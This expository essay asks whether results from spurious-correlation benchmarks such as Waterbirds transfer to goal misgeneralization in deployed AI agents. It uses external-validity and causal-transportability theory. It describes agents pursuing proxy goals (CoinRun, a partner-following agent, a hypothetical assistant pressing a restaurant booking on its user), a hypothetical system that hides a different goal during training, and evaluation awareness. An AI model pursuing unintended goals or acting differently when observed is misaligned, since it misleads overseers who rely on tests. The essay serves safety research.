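# Do results on synthetic spurious-correlation benchmarks transfer to goal misgeneralization in deployed agents?

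## The inference from a constructed benchmark to a deployed agent

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but can break elsewhere. A model that relies on this link has learned a shortcut, a rule that uses the spurious feature instead of the one its designers intended. Researchers study shortcuts with confound benchmarks, in which they make a feature correlate with the right answer in training, break that correlation at test time, and see which models depended on it.

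Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent, a system that chooses actions, stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training correctly rewarded. It resembles the failure that confound benchmarks test for, and people sometimes cite success on those benchmarks as evidence that a training method would keep real AI agents from pursuing the wrong goal. That inference requires several assumptions, because the benchmarks use data such as pictures of birds, while the agents may write code and make purchases.

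### Waterbirds, a benchmark with a planted shortcut

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, which became one of the most widely used confound benchmarks. The task is to classify each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of an existing photograph collection, using the outlines it includes, and pasted them onto backgrounds from a second collection. They used ocean or lake scenes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

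Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups of images, and the background matches the bird in only two of them. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly, but it would mislabel every waterbird in a forest and every landbird at sea.

Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization, looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss (a numerical penalty for error) over the *n* training examples:

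$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. Every image has the same weight in the average, so a small group has little influence on it. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier could get all 56 wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

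Sagawa and colleagues therefore also reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one where the spurious correlation fails. To measure it reliably, they balanced the test set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. After ordinary training, a standard image-recognition network scored 97.3% on average (with the groups weighted as in the training data) and 60.0% in its worst group. The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so the weakness appeared only on new images.

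A success on this benchmark looks as follows. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

where *P_g* is the distribution of examples in group *g*. The method requires someone to tell the training procedure which group each training image belongs to. Combined with an early stop to training, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, at the cost of a few points of average accuracy. The same early stop took ordinary training down to 6.7%.

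### CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin

The standard illustration of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward.

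Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward itself contained no mistake. Going right was a proxy goal, an unintended goal that had earned exactly as much reward during training as the intended goal of getting the coin.

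Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put the definition compactly. Let *R* be the intended reward and *R′* the proxy. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and let π^R and π^R′ be the policies that would maximize each reward. On the training environments *E* all three behave alike, and on the new environments *E′* the agent goes with the proxy:

$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

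In goal misgeneralization, unlike an ordinary breakdown, the agent remains competent. It can therefore do steady damage in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas a confused agent does little in particular. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional game by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before but followed the new partner and repeatedly incurred penalties.

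Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent does what was rewarded. Goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted two goals, "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", and the model's behaviour matched the second.

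### What a deployed agent is

Deployed agents are more complex than a CoinRun character. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as general-purpose models combined with tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are called scaffolding. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans, acts, checks the result and plans again, with much less human oversight than a chatbot gets. Companies use such agents for software engineering, research and customer service.

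A hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues shows how a proxy goal might arise in a deployed agent. An assistant learns to arrange a woman's social life while she always meets her friends in restaurants, so "book the meeting where she would like it" and "book a restaurant" earn the same approval. When a pandemic begins and she asks for a video call, the assistant tries to persuade her to book a restaurant instead. The correlation arose because a fact about the world happened not to vary during training, not because anyone planted it, and there are always many such facts. The length of an agent's task also matters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

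### How researchers draw the inference

Armstrong and colleagues openly drew this inference from benchmark to deployment. Their algorithm, ACE, examined images from the new CoinRun levels without reward information and proposed two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A human chose between them, and after further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin more often than a standard agent. In the abstract, they present this result as a sign of how people could come to trust autonomous agents in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations, although in the conclusion they call success in one test environment only a good start. CoinRun with a fixed coin is itself a confound benchmark, in which the model takes actions instead of labelling examples.

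More often the inference is implicit in the choice of tests. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a technique for fine-tuning language models on flawed data, in which the training prompts explicitly request the unwanted behaviour so that the model does not learn to produce it unasked. They tested it in four settings: programs that cheat on their tests, flattery of users who are wrong, abusive replies, and a spurious-correlation benchmark of restaurant reviews, where mentions of ambiance correlated with high ratings in training and low ratings at test time. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used a similar review task as one of four controlled stand-ins for misalignment. A restaurant-review classifier has no goal that could endanger anyone, so including it makes sense only if the way it fails, or the way a method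 repairs it, is informative about systems that do have such goals.

### Three things a benchmark result might show

How much evidence the inference needs depends on what someone wants to conclude, and there are at least three candidates.

The most modest conclusion from a benchmark is that a failure can happen, and one clear case is enough to show it. The game with the moved coin refutes the general rule that an agent trained on a correct reward will pursue what the reward describes. It does so even though the game is artificial and its designers went looking for the failure, because a counterexample need not be typical.

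A single case cannot show that method A beats method B. The two methods need the same data and comparable tuning, and the difference between them has to exceed the variation between training runs. Sagawa and colleagues designed Waterbirds with such comparisons in mind, balancing both the images used for tuning and the test set. They warned that tuning might be harder and noisier on skewed data, as in a typical application. Even a clean comparison ranks the methods on only one dataset. Choosing a method for another setting requires evidence that A stays ahead there, though the size of its advantage may change considerably. The ranking can weaken on another benchmark, as it did for group DRO on *Spawrious*, a test with dog breeds and backgrounds (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023).

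A claim about how often the failure will occur in use needs the sizes as well. For a classifier the arithmetic is simple. If *q_g* is the share of group *g* among the inputs the classifier meets in use, and *r_g* is its error rate on that group, then

$$\text{error rate in use} = \sum_{g} q_g \, r_g$$

A benchmark can estimate a classifier's error rate on each group, but the share of each group has to come from the setting where the classifier is used, because the benchmark's builders chose its shares of 95% and 5%. If the classifier errs on 40% of a group's photographs, that group adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall error when it makes up 1% of all photographs, and 20 points when it makes up half. Overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the mixture of the four groups, but this holds only for photographs like those in the four groups.

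The inference is weaker for agents because nobody has a list of the groups. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. In a companion article, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) invited other researchers to investigate that likelihood.

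### The transfer argument in four premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a general form for reasoning from benchmarks. A measurement *M* on a set of models *F* supports a conclusion *I* only together with further assumptions *A*:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

A benchmark score is a good estimate of performance on further examples from the same distribution if the test examples are numerous, independent of the model, and drawn independently from that distribution. For Waterbirds, further examples would be more birds pasted onto backgrounds by the same method. Stronger conclusions need more assumptions, and for these Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state the intended inference and the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference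 to what the evidence supports.

The inference is that if a method succeeds on confound benchmarks, it will make deployed agents less likely to pursue wrong goals. This inference is valid if four premises hold.

1. Success on the benchmark shows that the model relies less on the spurious feature.
2. Agents acquire wrong goals through the same kind of learning failure that gives classifiers their shortcuts.
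3. The method's effect survives the differences between the benchmark and the deployment, or someone can correct for those differences.
4. An agent's behaviour before deployment constrains its behaviour afterwards enough for someone to check that the effect has carried over.

Premise 1 is necessary because a score measures how many answers are right, while the argument is about the rule that produced them. When group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 86%, the natural interpretation is that the network now relies more on the bird and less on the water. The rest of the argument builds on that interpretation.

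Premise 2 connects labels to goals. Papers on goal misgeneralization describe a relationship of this kind. Langosco and colleagues write that the failure they study can resemble the use of unreliable features in supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and Shah and colleagues treat it as part of a wider family of robustness problems that includes spurious correlations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares it with shortcut learning but emphasizes shortcut reward functions, whereas other work emphasizes shortcut policies. The transfer argument requires more than a resemblance, because a method that acts on the cause of shortcuts must, by doing so, also act on the cause of wrong goals.

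Even if both of these hold, the method still has to work in a system that differs from the benchmark in size, training and task. Premise 3 is that it does, or that calculation can correct for the differences. The formula for the error rate in use is the simplest such correction. If a new setting differs from Waterbirds only in how common each group is, an analyst can put the new group shares into the formula to get the new error rate.

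Premise 4 requires that what developers observe before release rule out enough of the ways an agent could behave afterwards. Developers observe an agent in training and in tests, then release it into situations they have not seen. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical advanced systems that behave identically throughout training. One does what its designers intend, while the other pursues a different goal but knows that misbehaviour would bring a penalty. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

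## External validity: when a result obtained in one setting informs another

An effect found in one setting can shrink, vanish or reverse in another. Under Premise 3, either this does not happen or researchers can correct for it. Social scientists, biomedical researchers and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about when such an assumption is reasonable.

### Internal and external validity

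The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and he and Julian Stanley kept the distinction in an influential 1963 text. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself, and external validity concerns how far the finding holds for other populations, settings, treatments or outcomes. If researchers toss a coin to decide which of 2,000 men receive a drug, they can learn with some confidence whether it helped those men, but not whether it would help women.

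Later definitions vary in strictness. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, quotes the philosopher Francesco Guala, who calls a result externally valid if A causes B both in the experiment and in other circumstances of interest. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, quote a stricter definition from the economist Charles Manski, which requires outcomes in the treated group to have the same distribution as the outcomes of an actual programme. If a drug helps most patients in a trial but only a few in ordinary clinics, the trial result is externally valid under Guala's definition but not under Manski's.

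External validity is relative to a target, the setting that the result is meant to inform. The source is the setting where researchers obtained the result. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) sorts the possible differences between the two into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. One of its examples is a 2015 experiment in Miami by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers went door to door and encouraged voters to take the perspective of transgender people. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months.

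Someone who wants to use this result elsewhere has four things to worry about. The participants were registered voters who had answered a survey and then opened the door, and other adults may respond differently. A larger campaign might not find canvassers as good. The experimenters recorded answers to survey questions over three months, while a campaigner may care about behaviour over years. And the same voter might react differently in New York in 2020. Egami and Hartman write the effect of interest with an asterisk on everything that belongs to the target:

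$$\text{target effect} = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[\,Y^*(T^*=1,\,c^*) - Y^*(T^*=0,\,c^*)\,\right]$$

Here *P* is the population, *T* is the treatment (1 if a person receives it, 0 if not), *Y* is the outcome and *c* is the context. The experiment estimates the same expression without the asterisks.

Whether a difference between settings counts as one of population or of context depends on the data. Suppose researchers test a get-out-the-vote campaign in both safe and competitive districts across Florida. To predict its effect in New York, they can reweight the Florida results to match New York's mix of districts, which adjusts for this one variable. If they ran the experiment only in a safe district, reweighting cannot help, because they have no observations from a competitive one. They then have to assume that context alters the treatment's effect only through variables they have measured and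 can adjust for, which randomizing the treatment does not guarantee.

Differences in treatment and outcome are even harder to correct after the experiment, so Egami and Hartman advise researchers to make both as close to the target as possible from the start. An outcome measure must do more than capture the right concept. For example, attitudes one year and two years after a treatment may be the same concept in theory, yet the treatment's effect on them can differ a great deal.

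Researchers rarely analyze external validity explicitly. Egami and Hartman reviewed the causal studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 and found a formal analysis of external validity in 11% of the experimental studies and 13% of the observational ones. None discussed the conditions under which generalization would be credible. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that this is because listing threats to validity makes a researcher look prudent, while stating the assumptions that would permit a generalization invites people to attack them. They derive such assumptions from selection diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark which mechanisms may differ between source and target.

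### The sign of an effect and its size

A policymaker weighing costs against benefits needs to know how large an effect will be. Someone testing a theory often needs only its direction, which is easier to carry from one setting to another. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain why with a framework from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman, in which an outcome depends on all of its causes:

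$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_N)$$

An experiment varies one cause, *X₁*, of an outcome *Y* and holds the other causes fixed. The effect will be the same size at other values of those causes only if *X₁* makes a separate, linear contribution, as in *Y = βX₁ + g(X₂, …, X_N)*. For the effect to keep the same sign, *Y* only has to move in one direction as *X₁* rises, without the other causes reversing that direction.

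An example shows how much weaker the second requirement is. Let *Y = X₁X₂*, and suppose the experiment was run where *X₂* is 2, so raising *X₁* by one unit raises *Y* by two. Where *X₂* is 0.1, the same change raises *Y* by only 0.1. A forecast based on the experiment would have the right sign but be twenty times too high. The sign would be wrong only if *X₂* were zero or negative somewhere in the target.

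Kessler and Vesterlund's example is the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction for something of uncertain value tends to have overestimated it. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue, and public information about the item's value lowered that revenue. Oil executives bidding for drilling rights have more experience than students, so the sizes of these effects will very likely differ. But more bidders still means more people who may fail to see the curse, and public information still helps those people, so Kessler and Vesterlund expect both effects to keep the same direction.

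Some researchers are confident that a result will hold in a new setting because they understand why the effect occurs. Without that understanding, researchers can vary the conditions and see whether the effect keeps the same sign. Lauren Young's 2015 experiment in Zimbabwe tested whether fear discourages dissent by asking 671 opposition supporters to describe either a frightening situation or a relaxing one. Young could not safely measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she used hypothetical questions covering a range of risks and real but low-risk acts, such as wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. If fear reduces every measured form of dissent, and its effect on attendance lies between the smallest and largest measured effects, then fear must reduce attendance too.

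Egami and Hartman call the second condition the range assumption. It can fail, for example if fear has much less effect on people who are already willing to take large risks, and the experiment cannot test it. They also provide a statistical test for when the evidence is strong for some outcomes and weaker for others. The test uses a p-value for each outcome, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment had no effect in the predicted direction. With three outcomes, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by three, the second by two and the third by one, and then raises any value that is lower than the one before it to match. P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 become 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher can claim an effect on at least one outcome but not on at least two, even though two of the original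 p-values were below the threshold.

### Support factors and the extrapolator's circle

According to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a well-run trial establishes that a treatment played a causal role in producing an outcome in the setting where it was tested. The treatment's effect also depended on other conditions, which Cartwright calls support factors. A struck match, for example, lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen. Before concluding that the treatment will work in a target setting, a policymaker needs to know that it can play the same causal role there and that the support factors are present.

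One of Cartwright's standard examples is class size. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, its schools suddenly needed many more teachers and classrooms than they had, and the results were disappointing. Qualified teachers and adequate space had been support factors in Tennessee, and California's policy made them scarce. Repeating the Tennessee experiment in the same schools would not have exposed the problem, because a factor shared by every participant cannot explain differences between them.

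Finding out whether the target has what it needs raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a source because they cannot easily study the target. They can trust the source as a guide only if they know it resembles the target in the relevant respects. But if they knew that much about the target, they would have little need to study the source.

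Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the source. They then identify the steps where the target is likely to differ and compare the two at a later step, where any earlier difference that matters should be visible. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on grain, causes liver cancer in rats at low doses, while mice are highly resistant. The liver turns the poison into a reactive compound that damages DNA, and mice neutralize most of this compound before it can do this damage. A researcher can judge which animal is the better guide to humans by comparing the DNA damage in human liver cells with the damage in each species, without knowing every earlier step in the human liver.

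This works only if every route from the cause to the effect passes through the step under comparison. Reiss objects that the method also requires a great deal of knowledge, since biologists often accept a causal relation long before they understand its mechanism, and social mechanisms are even harder to learn. Steel concedes the point about social science. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson, 2024) nevertheless uses causal mechanisms as the basis for its account of evidence from several settings.

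Guala treats extrapolation as reasoning by analogy. At first he required the source and target to be similar in all relevant respects, a standard that no animal experiment meets. He later required similarity only in the respects that are relevant according to current background knowledge. He also pointed out that people can sometimes change the target to make it more like the experiment. When the US Federal Communications Commission planned to auction parts of the radio spectrum, the possible rules were too complex for theorists to predict their effects. Experimenters tried different rules in the laboratory, and the real auctions followed the ones that worked best. Designers have less to extrapolate if they can keep an institution close to the experiment, but this doesn't help with a target that already exists or that nobody controls.

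### Experiments without extrapolation

All of these proposals assume that an experimenter wants to generalize. The psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity* argues that many do not. They may instead want to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory. In one of Mook's examples, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. A prominent theory held that infants grow attached to whatever feeds them, but the monkeys clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one supplied the milk. This result counts against the theory whether or not wire mothers resemble anything in nature.

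Mook added that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. Artificiality can also strengthen a generalization, as when an effect appears under conditions that should have suppressed it. These arguments defend much research against the complaint that it is unrealistic, but they do not justify using its results as predictions. For example, refuting one theory of attachment does not establish how much a particular infant will cling.

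Reiss accepts that researchers want to learn about targets but thinks that the idea of external validity leads them to start in the wrong place. It suggests that they must first establish a causal claim about a source and then ask how far that claim extends. He compares this route with studying the target directly, perhaps by a less rigorous method. Let *q* be the probability that the claim about the source is true, *r* the reliability of the step from source to target, and *p* the probability that the best direct study would give the claim about the target. The detour is worthwhile only if

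$$rq > p$$

If *r* is 0.85, which Reiss considers generous, and a direct study would give 0.7, then *q* must exceed about 0.82. This calculation assumes that researchers must choose between the two routes, but they can often use both.

Reiss would start with a hypothesis about the target setting and ask what evidence it requires. Results from another setting can then support the hypothesis even if no one extrapolates them to the target. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, every known human carcinogen that scientists have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a new substance is a human carcinogen, it should cause cancer in some animal. A positive animal test therefore supports the hypothesis that the substance causes cancer in humans, whether or not that animal is a good model of humans. Reiss adds that researchers must also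 rule out other explanations before they are justified in believing the hypothesis.

Animal tests can also make a hypothesis more precise. Rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare cancer. Researchers later found the same cancer in exposed humans. Because this cancer has few other causes, they could attribute it to the chemical far more confidently than they could have attributed liver cancer in general.

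Reiss's argument also counts against trying to solve the problem by making experiments gradually more like the target. The results need not converge on the truth, because the factors that distort them can interact. An experiment with a little artificiality and a little selection bias may mislead more than one with a lot of either.

### Levitt, List and Camerer on laboratory behaviour

In the dictator game, a participant receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. More than 60% of participants usually give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Economists have taken such results as evidence that generosity and fairness matter in real markets. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, warned that the laboratory probably exaggerates them. Their model divides the utility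 *U* that a person gets from an action *a* into a moral part *M* and a financial part *W*:

$$U(a) = W(a;\, v) + M(a;\, v, s, n)$$

The stakes *v* affect both parts, while social norms *n* and scrutiny by others *s* affect only the moral one. Laboratory participants know that an experimenter is watching and usually play for small sums. Both conditions should make them more generous than people are in ordinary transactions. Levitt and List added that participants bring their own understanding of the game, and that volunteers may be unusually cooperative.

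Several experiments support the model. In a standard dictator game run by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 participants gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did, although Levitt and List note that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. When another team displayed a pair of eyes on the computer screen, the share of participants who gave anything rose from 55% to 88%. The evidence on stakes is mixed. One team found that the median offer fell from 40% to 20% of the money when the sum rose from $10 to $100, but another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

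List (2006) made the most direct comparison, using sports-card dealers. Buyers offered a price and sellers chose what quality to provide in return, with higher quality costing the seller more. In the laboratory, experienced dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. They did the same when List replaced the abstract goods with real baseball cards, whose condition is hard for an untrained buyer to judge. He then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who did not know they were in an experiment. There was little statistical relationship between price and quality when a dealer thought the buyer could not have the card graded or was unlikely to return, and quality was high only where the dealer had a reputation to protect.

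Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, replied with a reanalysis of List's data and a survey of other studies. A student term paper, *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), describes and criticizes both. Camerer compared how strongly quality rose with price in the laboratory and at the show among dealers from out of town, who had less reputation at stake. He found no statistically reliable difference. The term paper reports a separate regression on List's data in which the setting made a difference, significant at the 1% level. The two findings are compatible because they concern different effects. As the term paper describes it, the regression added a variable for the setting, which measures whether behaviour differed on average, whereas Camerer tested whether the response to price differed. His sample was also small, so his failure to find a reliable difference is weak evidence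 that none exists.

In the survey, Camerer found six other studies that closely matched a laboratory experiment to a field setting, and judged that only one showed a clear difference. Among more than 20 looser comparisons, he found two with very different results. The term paper disputes some of these judgments. Camerer dismissed one study, in which cheating was more common in the field, because it did not report whether the difference was significant. The term paper analyzed the raw data and found that the difference was significant. Its author also thinks even one failure in six is reason for caution when the size of an effect matters for policy.

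Camerer also doubted that scrutiny distorts results much, since participants have no consistent idea of what an experimenter hopes to see. The term paper responds with a hypothetical dictator game in which nobody wants to give anything, but 40% of participants believe that the experimenter expects them to give half and the rest believe that they should give nothing. The average gift would be 20%, the same as in real experiments, even though nobody was generous and participants disagreed about what the experimenter wanted. Fewer people give in this example than in real experiments, but it shows that inconsistent expectations can still distort results.

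### Showing a mechanism and forecasting its effect

In his broadest argument, Camerer distinguished a policy view, on which an experiment should help predict what will happen in a particular setting, from a scientific view, on which it contributes to knowledge of general principles. On the scientific view, he wrote, whether the laboratory generalizes to the field is "both irrelevant and often unknowable".

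Kessler and Vesterlund think that this goes too far, because a principle is general only if it applies in other environments with similar characteristics. They also find that the two sides disagree less than it seems. Levitt and List had written that qualitative findings from the laboratory probably generalize even where the magnitudes do not, and few experimenters claim that the magnitudes do. The term paper points out that Levitt and List themselves relied on laboratory experiments to argue that scrutiny matters. For that argument, the experiments only had to show that being watched can change what people do.

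The card dealers show that an effect can keep its direction across settings and still become too weak to matter in practice. At the card show, their reciprocity did not reverse, but it faded to almost nothing when they had no reputation to protect, which made it of little use to a buyer. An experiment such as a confound benchmark can show that a mechanism exists and can operate under some conditions. Forecasting what deployed agents will do also requires knowing how common those conditions are in deployment and how strongly the mechanism acts there relative to everything else that affects the outcome.

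## Transportability: computing an effect in a new setting from results in an old one

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability shows when researchers can calculate an effect in a target setting without running an experiment there. An analyst draws a graph of what causes what, marks where the source and target may differ, and checks whether source experiments and observations of the target together determine the effect. If they do, the theory gives a formula for calculating it, which is the kind of correction that Premise 3 allows for.

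### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It summarizes a set of functions. In a study of a treatment *X*, an outcome *Y* and patients' age *Z*, the functions might be

$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)$$

where each *u* stands for background causes that nobody measured. The analyst needs to know which variables enter each function but not what the functions look like. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger commitment than drawing one. Without an arrow from *Z* to *Y*, for example, the graph would imply that age has no direct influence on the outcome.

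The operator do(*x*) represents an intervention that replaces the function for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leaves every other function unchanged, so P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the distribution of outcomes if everyone received *x*. The ordinary conditional probability P(*y* | *x*) describes only the people who received *x*, and a treatment that looks better by one measure can look worse by the other.

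*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary clinic. Doctors give one drug to the oldest 20% of patients, none of whom would recover on any treatment, and a second drug to everyone else. In one version, 40% of all patients would recover on the first drug and 30% on the second. Yet the second drug looks better in the clinic's records, because 37.5% of the patients who took it recovered and nobody on the first drug did. A randomized trial avoids this error because it assigns the drugs by coin toss, regardless of age.

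### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim represent two settings in one graph, called a selection diagram, by adding selection nodes, or S-nodes. An S-node points to every variable whose function or background causes might differ between source and target. The analyst assumes that a variable without an S-node arises in the same way in both settings. If every variable has an S-node, the settings share no known mechanism and the source experiments are useless for the target.

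An effect is transportable if, in every pair of models that fits the diagram, it is uniquely determined by observations and experiments in the source together with observations alone in the target.

The simplest way to establish transportability is to find a set of variables *Z* that separates the S-nodes from the outcome. Once the analyst knows *X* and *Z*, learning which setting a case comes from must provide no further information about *Y*. In symbols, the condition is

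$$(Y \perp S \mid Z, X) \ \text{in} \ D_{\overline{X}}$$

where the bar means that the analyst has deleted all arrows into *X*, as an intervention would. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. An analyst can check the condition by tracing every path from an S-node to *Y*. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, except where two arrows on the path meet at that variable. Such a meeting point already blocks the path, and holding it fixed opens the path again.

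If *Z* contains only variables that the treatment cannot affect, the formula follows in two steps. Let *s\** stand for being in the target:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\,P(z \mid do(x), s^*) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The first step splits the population by *z*. The second uses S-admissibility to remove *s\** from the first factor, which can then be estimated from the source experiment. The second factor becomes the distribution of *z* in the target, which can be estimated from observation alone.

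### Age, language skill and a biomarker

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main examples, someone wants to use the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, an S-node points only to age. Age is then S-admissible, and the formula above applies. An analyst averages the trial's effects across age groups, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

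In the second example, *Z* is language skill, which affects neither treatment nor outcome but varies with age, and nobody recorded age. The two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier. The arrows from the S-node and from age both point to language skill, so the path from the S-node to the outcome is already blocked. The correct formula is therefore P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = P(*y* | do(*x*)), with no adjustment. Reweighting by skill would introduce an error, because New Yorkers at a given skill level are younger than their counterparts in Los Angeles. The measured data could be identical in both examples, so an analyst has to know the causes to choose the correct formula.

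In a third example, *Z* is a biomarker such as cholesterol, which lies on the path from a drug to heart disease. The cities differ in how strongly the drug changes the marker. Weighting by how common each cholesterol level is in New York would be wrong, because the drug itself changes those levels. If nothing unmeasured influences both the drug's use and the marker, the correct weights are the marker's distribution among New Yorkers who take the drug:

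$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x)$$

### An effect that no formula can transport

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give the smallest case in which transport is impossible. In this case, a hidden cause influences both treatment and outcome, and an S-node points to the outcome. They prove this by constructing two models that match on all the available data but imply different values for the target effect.

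A drug example illustrates their construction. Half of the population has a hidden trait, and people choose to take the drug exactly when they have it. In the source, patients recover only if they have the drug or the trait but not both. Nobody there recovers when people choose for themselves, but half recover in an experiment that gives everyone the drug. In the target, everyone recovers when people choose for themselves. This could be because patients there recover if they have both the drug and the trait, or neither. It could also be because they recover regardless of what they take. If doctors gave everyone in the target the drug, half would recover under the first explanation and all would recover under the second. The permitted data cannot distinguish the two explanations, however much of it is collected.

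Bareinboim and Pearl then generalized this pattern to what they call an s-hedge, and proved that a causal effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it. An s-hedge consists of two nested groups of variables, each connected by hidden common causes and each containing a variable with an S-node. Only the larger group includes the treatment, and both lead to the outcome. Their algorithm breaks an effect into pieces and tries to obtain each one from source experiments or target observations. It always finds a formula if one exists, so if it fails, the effect is not transportable under the same assumptions.

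Pearl (2012) states an equivalent test in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. An effect is transportable exactly when these rules can rewrite it so that no term contains both an S-node and the do-operator. Terms without an S-node come from the source, and terms without the do-operator come from observing the target.

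These results allow the functions to take any form. An analyst who can defend a stronger assumption, such as that two causes do not interact, may be able to transport an effect that could not be transported without that assumption.

### A diagram for training methods

The same approach can represent the transfer argument. Let the unit be a training run, so that the two populations are the runs in a benchmark study and the runs that produce deployed agents. *X* is the training method, *R* is how much the resulting model relies on the spurious feature, and *Y* is whether the model fails or misbehaves in use. *Z* is the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data. A minimal diagram has these arrows:

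$$S \rightarrow Z \rightarrow R \rightarrow Y, \qquad X \rightarrow R$$

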